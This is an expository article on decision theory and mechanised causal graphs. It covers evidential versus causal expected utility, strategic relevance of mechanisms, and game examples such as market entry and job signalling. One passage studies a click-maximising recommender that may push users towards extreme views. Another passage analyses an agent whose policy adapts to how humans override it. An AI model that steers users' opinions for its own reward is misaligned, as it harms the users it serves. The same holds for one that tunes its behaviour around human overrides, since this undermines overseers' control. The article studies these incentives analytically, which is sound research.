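# How an agent's knowledge of causal mechanisms affects its choices

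## What it means to know how an action leads to an outcome

Decision theory studies how an agent with given aims and beliefs should choose among the available acts. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses acts based on their likely effects, such as a person, a firm, an animal, or sometimes a computer program. These choices usually rest on beliefs about causes. A farmer irrigates because they believe water makes crops grow. A farmer who thought wet soil merely accompanied good harvests would have no reason to irrigate. Causal beliefs therefore change what an agent does, and its actions can in turn change what it ought to believe about the world and itself.

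The most familiar kind of causal knowledge is knowledge of the mechanism that leads from an act to its outcome. People who visit the doctor are ill more often than people who do not, but avoiding the doctor makes nobody healthier, as Schulte and Poupart (2024) point out in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. Someone who knew only the statistics might avoid the doctor in the hope of being healthier. An agent can be wrong or unsure about which things are effects of an act and which merely accompany it.

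An agent may also know something about the causes of its own choice. *Intervention*, a chapter of an online textbook on decision-making, uses the example of *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that makes infected rats less afraid of cats. Suppose that in people it encourages a fondness for cats and occasionally does serious harm. In the example, doting on a cat does not cause the harm, but someone who notices that they are about to dote on one has perhaps learned something about their health. Should that count against doing it? And is the act still evidence about their health if they already know how fond of cats they are?

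Other agents may react to the rule by which an agent chooses as well as to its individual actions. A landlord who knows that a tenant will pay any increase raises the rent before the tenant has paid anything. The tenant therefore needs to evaluate rules for answering increases, and the best rule also depends on how the landlord chooses. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) formalises this dependence by having agents select their rules in response to both the parameters of the game and one another's rules. Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice, is the extreme case.

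### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, borrow a small example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar or a minor earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can prompt a call from the security company. Arrows run from burglar and earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to call. Because no arrow runs from earthquake to call, the graph implies that earthquakes prompt calls only through the alarm.

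Mechanisms determine how strongly one variable depends on another. A mechanism is the rule by which a variable depends on its direct causes, often expressed as a conditional probability distribution. The conditional probability of X given Y, written P(X | Y), is P(X and Y) divided by P(Y), which is the share of Y cases in which X also holds. The alarm's mechanism gives the probability that it rings, given whether there is a burglar and whether there is an earthquake. A more sensitive sensor would change that mechanism without changing any of the arrows.

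Graphs also help show when a piece of information is redundant. C screens off A from B if A gives no further information about B once one knows C. For example, a call from the security company is evidence of a burglary, but a householder who can already hear the alarm learns nothing more about the burglary from the call, because the alarm screens off the call from the burglary.

### Observing and intervening

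The standard illustration of the difference between a sign and a cause is the barometer, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* credits to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A drop in air pressure moves the instrument and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. Suppose that storms come on 20% of days, and that the needle falls before 90% of storms and on 10% of other days. Over a thousand days that gives:

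| | Needle falls | Needle stays up | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No storm | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All days | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Someone who sees that the needle has fallen can use the first column to estimate the chance of a storm. There was a storm on 180 of those 260 days, so P(storm | needle down) = 180/260, or about 69%. If the needle has stayed up, the probability is 20/740, or under 3%.

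Now suppose that the same person pushes the needle down with a finger. Ordinary conditioning on "the needle is down" would again give 69%. Pearl (1994) starts from this problem in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*. Observing the reading and setting it are not equally informative about an approaching storm, but a probability distribution alone cannot distinguish them. Pearl therefore adds a second kind of conditioning. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. On the graph, this means erasing the arrows into X and keeping the rest. In Pearl's account, each such action overrides one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged.

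To do the calculation one has to put the air pressure in. Suppose it is low on 250 of the thousand days, that 200 of those days bring storms, and that no other day does. The needle falls on 225 of the low-pressure days and on 35 of the rest, which reproduces the table exactly. The graph is needle ← pressure → storm, and the probability of any combination of values is the product of the three mechanisms:

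P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

Pushing the needle removes the middle factor and puts a fixed value in its place. What remains is

P(storm | do(needle down)) = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.20

which is the figure for storms on any day at all. A finger on the needle does nothing to the sky.

The pressure screens off the needle from the storm. A storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days, whether the needle fell (180 of 225 days) or not (20 of 25). For a person who already knows the pressure is low, the probability of a storm is therefore 80% whether they saw the needle drop or pushed it down themselves. Pearl shows that this holds generally. When all the direct causes of a variable are held fixed, observing its value leads to the same probabilities as setting it. This matters when the variable is the agent's own act.

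None of this follows from the table alone. The same thousand days could have come from a world in which barometers cause storms, where pushing the needle would raise the probability of a storm to 69%. Druzdzel and Simon (1993) use the same two variables in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* to show that without the direction of causation, one cannot tell whether moving the barometer by hand will affect the weather. A causal model therefore has to contain more than frequencies. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes it as a family of distributions, with one for each possible intervention and one for the case where nobody intervenes.

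An agent that does not know the mechanism can still choose. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) describes an agent that considers several causal models, works out the effect of each act in each model, and averages the results, weighted by its belief in each model. For example, suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that weather causes changes in barometers and that barometers cause changes in weather. If the probability of a storm after pushing the barometer is 20% under one model and 69% under the other, the agent would put it at about 45%.

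That person could also learn from the push. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) shows, for this kind of case, that setting the barometer and then looking at the weather can distinguish the two hypotheses. Only watching the needle and the sky cannot, because both hypotheses predict the same table. If no storm follows the push, belief in the ordinary hypothesis should rise from 50% to about 72%, because that result had a probability of 0.8 under the ordinary hypothesis and about 0.31 under its rival.

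### Decisions in a causal graph

To get from probabilities to a choice, an agent needs utilities, which are numbers that measure how much it values each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. It is easy to forget that these probabilities can depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Suppose passing has a utility of 10 and failing 0, the effort of studying subtracts 2, and studying raises the chance of passing from 30% to 80%. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3.

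An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph with ordinary chance variables, decision nodes for what the agent chooses, and utility nodes for what the agent cares about. Arrows into a decision node come from the variables the agent can observe before choosing. The inventors of these diagrams did not want the arrows read causally, though Pearl notes that most practising analysts assume causal information anyway. Everitt and colleagues use the term "causal influence diagram" for the version in which every arrow is causal.

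Take someone who looks at the barometer in the morning and decides whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it costs 1 and getting soaked costs 4. The agent here picks a decision rule, which is a map from what it observes to what it does and is the mechanism of the decision node. There are four rules that leave nothing to chance:

| Decision rule | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always carry the umbrella | −1.00 |
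| Never carry it | −0.80 |
| Carry it only if the needle has fallen | −0.34 |
| Carry it only if the needle has stayed up | −1.46 |

The third is best because it costs 1 on 26% of days and 4 on the 2% of days when a storm arrives without warning. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent's policy as all of its decision rules together, so with a single decision the policy is just the decision rule. If the needle jams, its position carries no information, and the best policy is never to carry the umbrella. The best rule for one variable thus depends on the mechanism of another. A mechanised causal graph, which adds a node for each variable's mechanism, can show this dependence as an arrow between mechanism nodes.

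An influence diagram contains a probability distribution for every variable except the decisions. According to Everitt and colleagues, decisions have none because they are made from outside the model. This makes sense when the purpose is to find the best policy, because a distribution for a decision, such as a 0.7 probability of carrying an umbrella, would already be a policy. Leaving out these distributions also lets the analyst try every policy, or add and remove observations, while keeping the same description of the world.

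In an influence diagram, however, the only arrows into the decision come from what the agent has observed. By Pearl's result about direct causes, observing the act and setting it must then give the same expected utilities, whatever the agent's policy. Such a diagram cannot represent a person whose fondness for cats may come from a parasite, because the act then has a cause that the agent cannot see. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, therefore depart from influence diagrams and give the decision a probability distribution like any other variable. They point out that one must then say how that distribution should enter the calculation of expected utility, and that evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about this.

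### Evidential and causal expected utility

Write A for the agent's act and U for its utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose performance would be the best news about outcomes, that is, the act a with the highest value of

E[U | A = a]

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells it to choose the act with the best expected causal effect, the one with the highest value of

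E[U | do(A = a)]

E is the expected value. Both formulas also condition on anything the agent has observed before choosing, and they differ only in the do operator.

The causal and evidential formulas for expected utility often give the same result. Studying raises a student's probability of passing under either formula, as long as studying and passing have no common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a case where the formulas disagree. On 20% of days, a woman named Cheryl has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. The deficiency makes her more likely to eat bananas, with probability 0.9 on deficient days and 0.1 on others, and it affects her chance of a migraine with the same two probabilities. The bananas do not affect the migraines. She gains 1 unit of utility from a banana and loses 20 from a migraine.

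The banana stands to the deficiency just as the needle stood to the storm, so eating one raises the probability that she is deficient to about 69%, and with it the probability of a migraine to about 65%. If she does not eat one, the probability of a migraine is about 12%. Hence

E[U | banana] ≈ 1 − 20 × 0.65 ≈ −12

E[U | no banana] ≈ −20 × 0.12 ≈ −2.4

and by the evidential formula she should leave the banana alone. An intervention cuts the arrow from deficiency to banana, and the probability of a migraine is then 26% whatever she does:

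E[U | do(banana)] = 1 − 20 × 0.26 = −4.2

E[U | do(no banana)] = −20 × 0.26 = −5.2

By the causal formula she should eat it.

There are other ways to state CDT besides the do-formula, including older ones. Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, proposed that disputes over cases like Cheryl's depend on whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Hitchcock (2016) develops their idea in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*. Schwarz (2017), in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, finds three problems with it and thinks that fixing them leads more or less back to the theories that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms published in the early 1980s. Lewis's theory doesn't use interventions. Its agent considers each hypothesis about how the things it cares about depend on its acts, calculates an act's utility under each, and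 weights the results by the hypotheses' probabilities before the act. Cheryl considers two hypotheses, that a migraine is coming whatever she eats (26%) and that none is coming whatever she eats (74%). The expected utility of eating the banana is then 0.26 × (1 − 20) + 0.74 × 1 = −4.2, the same as before.

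## How a policy depends on the mechanisms the agent knows

Cheryl's calculation assumed that deficiency, bananas and migraines depend on one another in a particular way. If bananas began to cause migraines, the calculation would change, and she would have a reason to stop eating them once she found out. Until then, she would keep eating them. A policy can therefore depend on mechanisms, provided the agent has some way of knowing about them.

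### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues use an example small enough to solve completely. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise.

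If the mouse heads right, it finds the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. Hence

P(cheese | heads right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

P(cheese | heads left) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the first is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70 and the second is 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30, so the mouse should head right. For other values, subtract the second line from the first. The difference is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is positive when p and q are on the same side of one half and negative when they are on opposite sides. The best decision rule is therefore:

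| | Cheese usually on the right (q > 0.5) | Cheese usually on the left (q < 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse usually keeps its footing (p > 0.5) | Head right | Head left |
| Mouse usually slips (p < 0.5) | Head left | Head right |

In the bottom row, the mouse does best by heading away from the cheese, because it expects to slide back towards the cheese. If p or q is exactly 0.5, both directions are equally good.

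### From the example to the graph

The ordinary causal graph here is choice → position → cheese eaten. The mechanised causal graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, with an arrow to the variable it governs. The mouse's decision rule governs its choice, the ice (parameter p) governs its position, and the placement of the cheese (parameter q) governs whether it eats.

That leaves the arrows between mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues find them by holding all the other mechanisms fixed, varying one, and checking whether the remaining one responds. Keep q at 0.9 and lower p from 0.75 to 0.25, and the best rule changes from right to left, so there is an arrow from the ice to the decision rule. Keep p at 0.75 and lower q from 0.9 to 0.1, and the best rule changes again, which gives a second arrow:

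ice → decision rule ← placing of the cheese

No arrows run the other way, since forcing the mouse to head left would change neither the ice nor where the cheese goes.

The properties of ice hold before the mouse acts, and the mouse can learn about them, so nothing travels backwards in time. Both arrows seem to run backwards because the mouse chooses before it slips or finds anything. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the term "backwards causality" in a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. Their example is Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass greener, and who might water less if his lawn were of a type that needed less water. The properties of grass also hold before he acts, and he can learn about them.

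Kenton and colleagues explain where such an arrow comes from by considering a learner that makes the same kind of choice repeatedly. In the mouse example, how the cheese is placed on the first day influences what the mouse finds, which influences the rule it follows on the second day. If one leaves the first day's events out of the graph, an arrow runs directly from the first day's placing to the second day's rule. Treating the placing as a single mechanism for both days, and the rule as another, gives the mechanised graph. One can measure the decision rule by watching many trials after the mouse has stopped learning.

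Much causal research assumes that mechanisms have no arrows between them. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which presents a statistical method with applications to social surveys, relies on the principle that mechanisms "do not inform or influence each other", and so treats a change in one mechanism as independent of changes in the others. The principle suits physical laws. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, however high or low the country is.

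The mouse violates the principle in two ways. Changing q can change the decision rule, and knowing the rule gives information about p and q. If a well-informed mouse heads right, then p and q are either both at least one half or both at most one half. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for decision rules and for any mechanism that is strategically relevant to one. They say this is likely in sociological data. Surveys often record people's choices, so the principle needs separate justification there.

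### Changes the agent knows about and changes it does not

A pre-policy intervention is a change the agent knows about before it chooses its policy. A post-policy intervention happens after the agent has chosen, so the policy cannot depend on it. In a mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention sets a mechanism node, and its effects can spread along the arrows to the decision rule. A post-policy intervention acts on an ordinary variable and does not change the mechanism nodes, including the decision rule.

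Suppose someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1:

| | Direction | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Right | 0.70 |
| After the change, if the mouse knows | Left | 0.70 |
| After the change, if the mouse does not know | Right | 0.30 |

The uninformed mouse would have done better by tossing a coin, which gives it a 0.50 chance whatever p and q are. It does badly under the new placing because its rule suited the old one.

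Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, stress that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what agents know when they choose, although the words "before" and "after" suggest a difference in timing. If a technician warns a barometer's owner today that he will disable the barometer next month, the change is pre-policy. If he disabled it yesterday and the owner has not noticed, the change is post-policy for the owner.

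How much a warning helps depends on how the mechanism changes. The person with the umbrella carried it only when the needle had fallen, which gave an expected utility of −0.34. If the needle jams low without their knowledge, they carry the umbrella every day and get −1.00. If they knew, they would leave it at home and get −0.80. If the needle jams high, they leave the umbrella at home whether or not they know about the fault, so a warning doesn't help.

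Whether a change is pre-policy or post-policy also depends on how quickly the agent can adapt. MacDermott and colleagues contrast a person, who can put on a coat as soon as it turns cold, with a species, which may need many generations to evolve thicker fur. A sudden cold winter can therefore be a pre-policy change for the person and a post-policy change for an animal that has only the fur it inherited.

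Knowing a mechanism is also different from observing its result. Kenton and colleagues discuss an artificial agent whose actions a human can override. Like the ice, the override means that what the agent chooses is not always what happens, and the agent's best rule can depend on how the human tends to override it. An earlier diagram, by Langlois and Everitt (2021), had an arrow from the override to the policy, which could suggest that the agent sees, before it acts, whether the human has stepped in. A mechanised graph uses different arrows for these two kinds of knowledge. An arrow between mechanisms means that the agent's rule depends on how the human tends to override it, while an arrow into the decision itself would mean that the agent sees whether the human is overriding it this time.

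### What it is worth to know a mechanism

Being wrong about q lowers the mouse's chance of finding the cheese from 0.70 to 0.30. Often, though, an agent is only unsure. Suppose the mouse thinks q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Averaged over these two values, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so the mouse has a 0.50 chance of finding it whichever way it goes. If the mouse learns q before it chooses, it heads for the likelier side and has a 0.70 chance in both cases. Learning the mechanism therefore raises its chance of finding the cheese by 0.20.

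The mouse could also get part of the way there by learning from experience:

| What the mouse learns before choosing | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Where the cheese was last time | 0.66 |
| The value of q | 0.70 |
| Where the cheese is this time | 0.75 |

The second row follows from Bayes' rule. If the cheese was on the right last time, the probability that q is 0.9 rises from 50% to 90%. The probability that the cheese is on the right again is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a mouse that heads right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66. A single trial therefore gives the mouse most of the benefit of knowing q. The value in the last row is higher than in the third because the cheese is sometimes on the less likely side, which even a mouse that knows the mechanism can't predict.

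A mechanism is worth learning about only if the mouse might change its rule as a result. Suppose that q is either 0.9 or 0.6, with equal probability. The mouse's chance of success is then either 0.70 or 0.55, but it should head right in both cases, so it gains nothing by finding out which is true. A mouse that is already 90% sure that q is 0.9 rather than 0.1 gains only 0.04 by learning the truth, because it would head right anyway and be mistaken only one time in ten.

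The value of knowing one mechanism also depends on the others. If q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, a mouse that never slips (p = 1) raises its chance of success from 0.50 to 0.90 by learning q. If the ice sends the mouse either way with equal probability (p = 0.5), learning q doesn't help, because the mouse has no influence over where it ends up.

### Which mechanisms can matter

In larger problems it would be tedious to try every combination of numbers. There is a test that uses only the arrows. It relies on d-separation, a way of telling from a causal graph whether one variable can carry information about another once certain variables are known. A path in the graph is a sequence of neighbouring variables with no repeats, whichever way the arrows point. Whether information can pass along it depends on the variables in between:

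- In a chain A → B → C, knowing B blocks the path. This is the case of the earthquake and the security company's call, with the alarm as B.
- In a fork A ← B → C, knowing B also blocks the path. This is the case of the needle and the storm, with air pressure as B.
- In a collider A → B ← C, the path is blocked to begin with, and it opens if one learns B or anything that B influences.

In a collider, two unrelated causes become informative about each other once the agent knows their common effect. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, each has a probability of 1%, and a householder's alarm rings if and only if at least one of them occurs. When the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary rises to about 50%. If the householder then hears that there was an earthquake, that probability falls back to 1%, because the earthquake already accounts for the alarm.

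A set of known variables d-separates A from C if it blocks every path between them. A and C are then independent, given those variables, under any probabilities that fit the graph. If some path stays open, A and C are dependent, given those variables, under some of those probabilities.

Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, use this idea to work out which decision rules an agent needs to know in order to optimise another. They had games in mind, where the rules may belong to different players. Hammond and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues extend the idea to the mechanism of any variable. A mechanism is strategically relevant to a decision if changing it, with the other mechanisms held fixed, can change the best decision rule. The graphical test for this is called s-reachability:

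1. Take the graph without any arrows between mechanisms.
2. Give the variable in question an extra parent, which stands for its mechanism.
3. Treat the decision, and everything the agent observes before making it, as known.
4. Check whether an open path leads from the extra parent to any of the agent's utilities that the decision can influence.

The test is based on how the agent chooses. For each possible observation, it wants the act with the highest expected utility, given that act and that observation. A mechanism can change the best rule only by changing those expected utilities, which it can do only if an open path connects the mechanism to the utilities. Utilities that the decision cannot influence don't affect the choice, because they are the same whichever act the agent chooses.

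In the mouse's case, the extra parent of the position has an open path through the position to the cheese, because the mouse chooses before it knows where it will end up. In the barometer's case, air pressure influences both the needle and the storm, and the person sees the needle before deciding about the umbrella. Adding an extra parent to represent the needle's mechanism makes the needle a collider between that parent and the air pressure. Because the person has seen the needle, the path from the extra parent to the air pressure is open, and it continues through the storm to the utility. The needle's mechanism is therefore strategically relevant, which is why a jammed needle can change the best rule.

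Now suppose the person also has an accurate reading of the pressure from another instrument. The path from the needle's mechanism has to pass through the pressure, and knowing the pressure blocks it. Applied to each mechanism in turn, the test gives:

| Mechanism | Relevant if the person sees only the needle? | Relevant if they also know the pressure? |
|---|---|---|
| How the needle responds to pressure | Yes | No |
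| How often the pressure is low | Yes | No |
| How pressure leads to storms | Yes | Yes |
| How bad it is to carry an umbrella or get soaked | Yes | Yes |

Calling a mechanism "relevant" means only that the best rule can depend on it. For particular numbers, the best rule may not. Koller and Milch (2001), in an earlier version of the article with the same title, note that one can choose probabilities and utilities so that a connection in the graph makes no difference to the best rule. For example, the mouse's rule is the same for q = 0.9 and q = 0.6, and if p is 0.5, no change in q gives the mouse a reason to turn round. But if the test finds no open path, the mechanism will not matter to an agent that chooses optimally, whatever the numbers are.

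An agent's own decision rules can also be strategically relevant to one another. Suppose someone hides a key in a drawer or on a shelf, and will later have time to search only one of the two. If they will remember where they put it, the best rule for searching is to look there, whatever their rule for hiding. If they expect to forget, the best place to search depends on their rule for hiding, and the best place to hide the key depends on their rule for searching. The arrows between the two rules then form a loop, which a mechanised graph allows among mechanisms but not among ordinary variables. Either "always the drawer" or "always the shelf" works perfectly if the person uses it for both hiding and searching. Hammond and colleagues say that an agent has "sufficient recall" when its decision rules form no such loop.

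The test also depends on what counts as a best rule. Koller and Milch's version, as extended to other mechanisms, requires the rule to prescribe the best act for every observation the agent might make. Hammond and colleagues compare this with a weaker standard, which requires only the highest expected utility overall. Under the weaker standard, how often an observation occurs can matter, because a rule's instructions for a situation that never arises don't affect its expected utility. Someone who can read the pressure directly would then need to know whether low pressure ever occurs, but only to find out whether their rule's instructions for low pressure matter.

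### Valuing something as a means or for itself

Both arrows into the mouse's decision rule look the same on the graph, but the mouse wants the cheese and cares about its own position only as a way of getting it. Kenton and colleagues distinguish these cases by labelling some arrows between mechanisms as terminal. They define the label through two experiments in which the experimenter makes variables stop responding to their usual causes and lets the agent know.

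An arrow from the mechanism of an outcome W to the mechanism of a variable V, such as the mouse's choice, is terminal if it meets two conditions. First, V's mechanism must still respond to W's mechanism when nothing further depends on W, which shows that the agent cares about W even when W leads to nothing else. Second, V's mechanism must stop responding when nothing depends on V, which shows that it was responding because of V's effects.

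The arrow from the ice is not terminal. If an experimenter handed out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ended up, and the mouse knew this, its position would not affect whether it got cheese, so it would have no reason to respond to how slippery the ice is. The arrow from the placing of the cheese passes the first part because nothing in the graph depends on whether the mouse eats. It passes the second because, if the mouse ended up left or right at random whatever it chose, it would have no reason to adjust its choice to where the cheese is.

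We can imagine the same experiment with people. A worker puts in more hours when the overtime rate goes up. If money could no longer buy anything, most people would stop responding to the rate, which suggests that they value money as a means, though a miser might still respond.

The labels depend on which variables the graph includes. If the mouse's graph omits the cheese, the mouse's position becomes the last variable, and the mouse appears to want to be on the right for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The designer's aim is an accurate reading if the graph includes the accuracy of the readings, but appears to be a certain kind of thermometer if it doesn't. Neither description is false, but a terminal arrow is evidence about an agent's ultimate aims only if the graph includes the variables further downstream.

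### A recommender trained on its users

So far, the only mechanism with arrows into it has been a decision rule. Kenton and colleagues examine a case where another mechanism has one, which makes the ordinary decision diagram misleading. A system that recommends articles and earns utility from clicks might push its users towards extreme views, because extreme users are easier to predict. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding such a system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's opinion before the recommendation, instead of for actual clicks.

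In the diagram of this proposal, the recommendation influences the user's later opinion. The recommendation also determines the predicted clicks, together with the model of the user's earlier opinion. No arrow leads from the later opinion to the predicted clicks. Everitt, Carey and colleagues argued that the recommender therefore has no incentive to control how opinions change.

Whether that is right depends on where the click predictor came from. Suppose its engineers fitted it to records of past users, who all started out with similar opinions. After a mild article, users clicked on 30% of what they saw. After an extreme one, the users whose views had hardened clicked on 60% and the rest on 20%. If extreme articles hardened the views of half the users, the average after an extreme article is

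0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

and the recommender, which maximises predicted clicks, shows extreme articles. If past users had been more resistant, so that only one in ten hardened, the predictor would give 24% for an extreme article and the recommender would show mild ones. The policy thus depends on how recommendations change people. In the mechanised graph this appears as a path:

how users' opinions respond → how the predictor scores articles → the recommender's policy

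The ordinary diagram does not show the path because it has no nodes for mechanisms. It shows only what depends on what once the predictor's scoring is fixed. The s-reachability test also misses the dependence because it holds the other mechanisms fixed. With a fixed predictor, a change in how users respond does not change the recommender's best policy, so the graph with mechanism nodes has no direct arrow from the mechanism for users' responses to the one for the recommender's policy.

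Kenton and colleagues suggest that one can read the path as goal-directed influence on users. That seems fair if "the system" includes collecting the records and fitting the predictor. The recommender alone gains nothing when a particular user's opinion changes. If extreme articles had no effect on a user's opinion, it would still predict 40% and still show that user the articles.

Kenton and colleagues also think that Everitt, Carey and colleagues probably had in mind a predictor that derives its predictions from the user model by a different procedure. The path would then be absent, and the original argument could hold. But the ordinary diagram is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which conclusion is correct. They therefore propose trusting this kind of analysis only when no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

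### What the arrows assume about the agent

One can find a mechanised graph by changing mechanisms and observing how an agent's policy changes, but the graph matches the s-reachability test only under certain assumptions. Kenton and colleagues make several such assumptions, three of which matter most here.

They assume, first, that the agent chooses optimally after every change. A mouse that always heads right out of habit won't respond to p or q, so the experiment will find no arrows. A mouse that changes direction with the colour of the walls will produce an arrow that the test excludes. Hammond and colleagues allow for a milder departure, in which agents settle for anything close enough to the best. Suppose the mouse will accept a chance of finding the cheese that is up to 0.10 below the best available. With p at 0.75, a mouse that is heading right needn't turn round until q falls below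 0.4, so the arrow still exists but takes a larger change to detect.

When two decision rules are equally good, Kenton and colleagues assume that the agent always picks the one that comes first in some fixed order. Otherwise, the mouse might change direction for no reason just as the experimenter altered something irrelevant. This is especially likely to cause errors in the test for terminal arrows, which deliberately makes all the mouse's rules equally good by removing the effect of its choice. If the mouse then happened to switch rules as the cheese moved, the arrow from the placing of the cheese would lose its terminal label, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the mouse was not choosing for the sake of the cheese. Hammond and colleagues avoid the need for a fixed order by having the mechanisms determine the whole set of acceptable rules. A mechanism is then relevant if changing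 it can change that set.

The remaining assumption is that the experimenter can change the mechanisms widely enough, and in a way that the agent can respond to. An experimenter who could vary q only between 0.6 and 0.9 would never see a well-informed mouse turn round, and so would miss an arrow. Kenton and colleagues therefore require that the experimenter can make a variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way, for example by making the ice always send the mouse in the opposite direction. This is easy in a simulation but often impossible with people or firms.

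It is harder to guarantee that the mouse is aware of a change. If it cannot find out about the change, the change amounts to a post-policy intervention, and the mouse behaves as before. It would also do so if the mechanism made no difference to its best rule. Only further trials, in which the mouse has time to learn, can distinguish the two cases. Hammond and colleagues avoid the problem in their basic framework by assuming that every agent knows all the parameters, and they acknowledge that dropping this assumption brings complications that they leave aside.

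## Changes that other agents know about before they choose

When several agents adjust to one another, as rivals, customers and employers do, the effect of a change depends on which of them know about it before they choose.

Suppose one firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter a market where another firm, the incumbent, has no competitors. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 4. If it enters and the incumbent accommodates it, each gets 2. If it enters and the incumbent fights by cutting prices, the entrant gets −1 and the incumbent gets 0. If the incumbent is free to choose, it accommodates, because 2 is better than 0. The entrant can work this out, so it enters and both get 2.

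Now suppose a contract with its customers obliges the incumbent to undercut any rival, which fixes its rule at "fight". The results, with the entrant's payoff first, depend on what the entrant expects:

| | Entrant expects a fight | Entrant expects accommodation |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent bound to fight | Stays out: (0, 4) | Enters: (−1, 0) |
| Incumbent free to choose | Stays out: (0, 4) | Enters: (2, 2) |

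The incumbent gains 2 by signing the contract if the entrant knows about it, and loses 2 if the entrant doesn't. An incumbent that thinks the entrant will find out with probability k expects a net gain of 4k − 2 from signing, so it should sign only if k is above one half.

The contract makes no difference in the left-hand column, because nobody tests it. The incumbent would therefore like the entrant to believe in a contract even if there isn't one, so the entrant has reason to doubt a mere announcement. An entrant that puts the probability of a fight at r expects 2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r from entering, and it stays out only if r is more than two thirds.

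### Rationality relations

Hammond and colleagues represent games like this with mechanised graphs in which the decision rules belong to different agents. In the entry game, an arrow runs from the incumbent's rule to the entrant's. To predict anything, they must also specify how each agent picks its rule. They use a rationality relation, which gives all the decision rules an agent might choose under each setting of the mechanisms it responds to. A combination of rules that satisfies every agent's relation is a rational outcome of the game.

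The usual relation requires each agent's rule to be a best response to the others' rules. If each agent has a single decision, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria, meaning combinations of rules in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Leaving randomised rules aside, the entry game has two. In the first, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In the second, the entrant stays out because the incumbent's rule is to fight. The second is an equilibrium because the incumbent never has to fight if the entrant stays out, so it loses nothing by having that rule. The stricter standard behind the s-reachability test also applies to situations that never arise, so it leaves only the first equilibrium. The incumbent's payoff of 2 without the contract assumes this equilibrium.

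If everyone knows about a change before choosing, one alters the game before finding the rational outcomes, but if the change is hidden, one finds the rational outcomes of the original game first and then alters it.

Hammond and colleagues' main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and knows which. She decides whether to go to university, and a firm that sees only whether she has a degree decides whether to hire her. A job is worth 5 to her, and university costs her 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm gets 3 from hiring a hard worker and −2 from hiring a lazy one. It gets −1 from rejecting a hard worker and 0 from rejecting a lazy one. There are three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

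| Worker's rule | Firm's rule | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never go | Hire anyone without a degree; hire graduates with any probability | 5 |
| Go half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hire graduates; hire others with probability 0.8 | 4 |
| Always go | Hire graduates; hire others with probability 0.6 or less | 3.5 |

A question about this game can therefore have more than one answer. Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university and the firm doesn't know. University costs her 1.5 on average. Under the second and third equilibria, the firm hires graduates, so her expected utility is 3.5. Under the first, the firm expects no graduates, so its rule for hiring them could be anything, and her expected utility could be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues give the two ends of that range.

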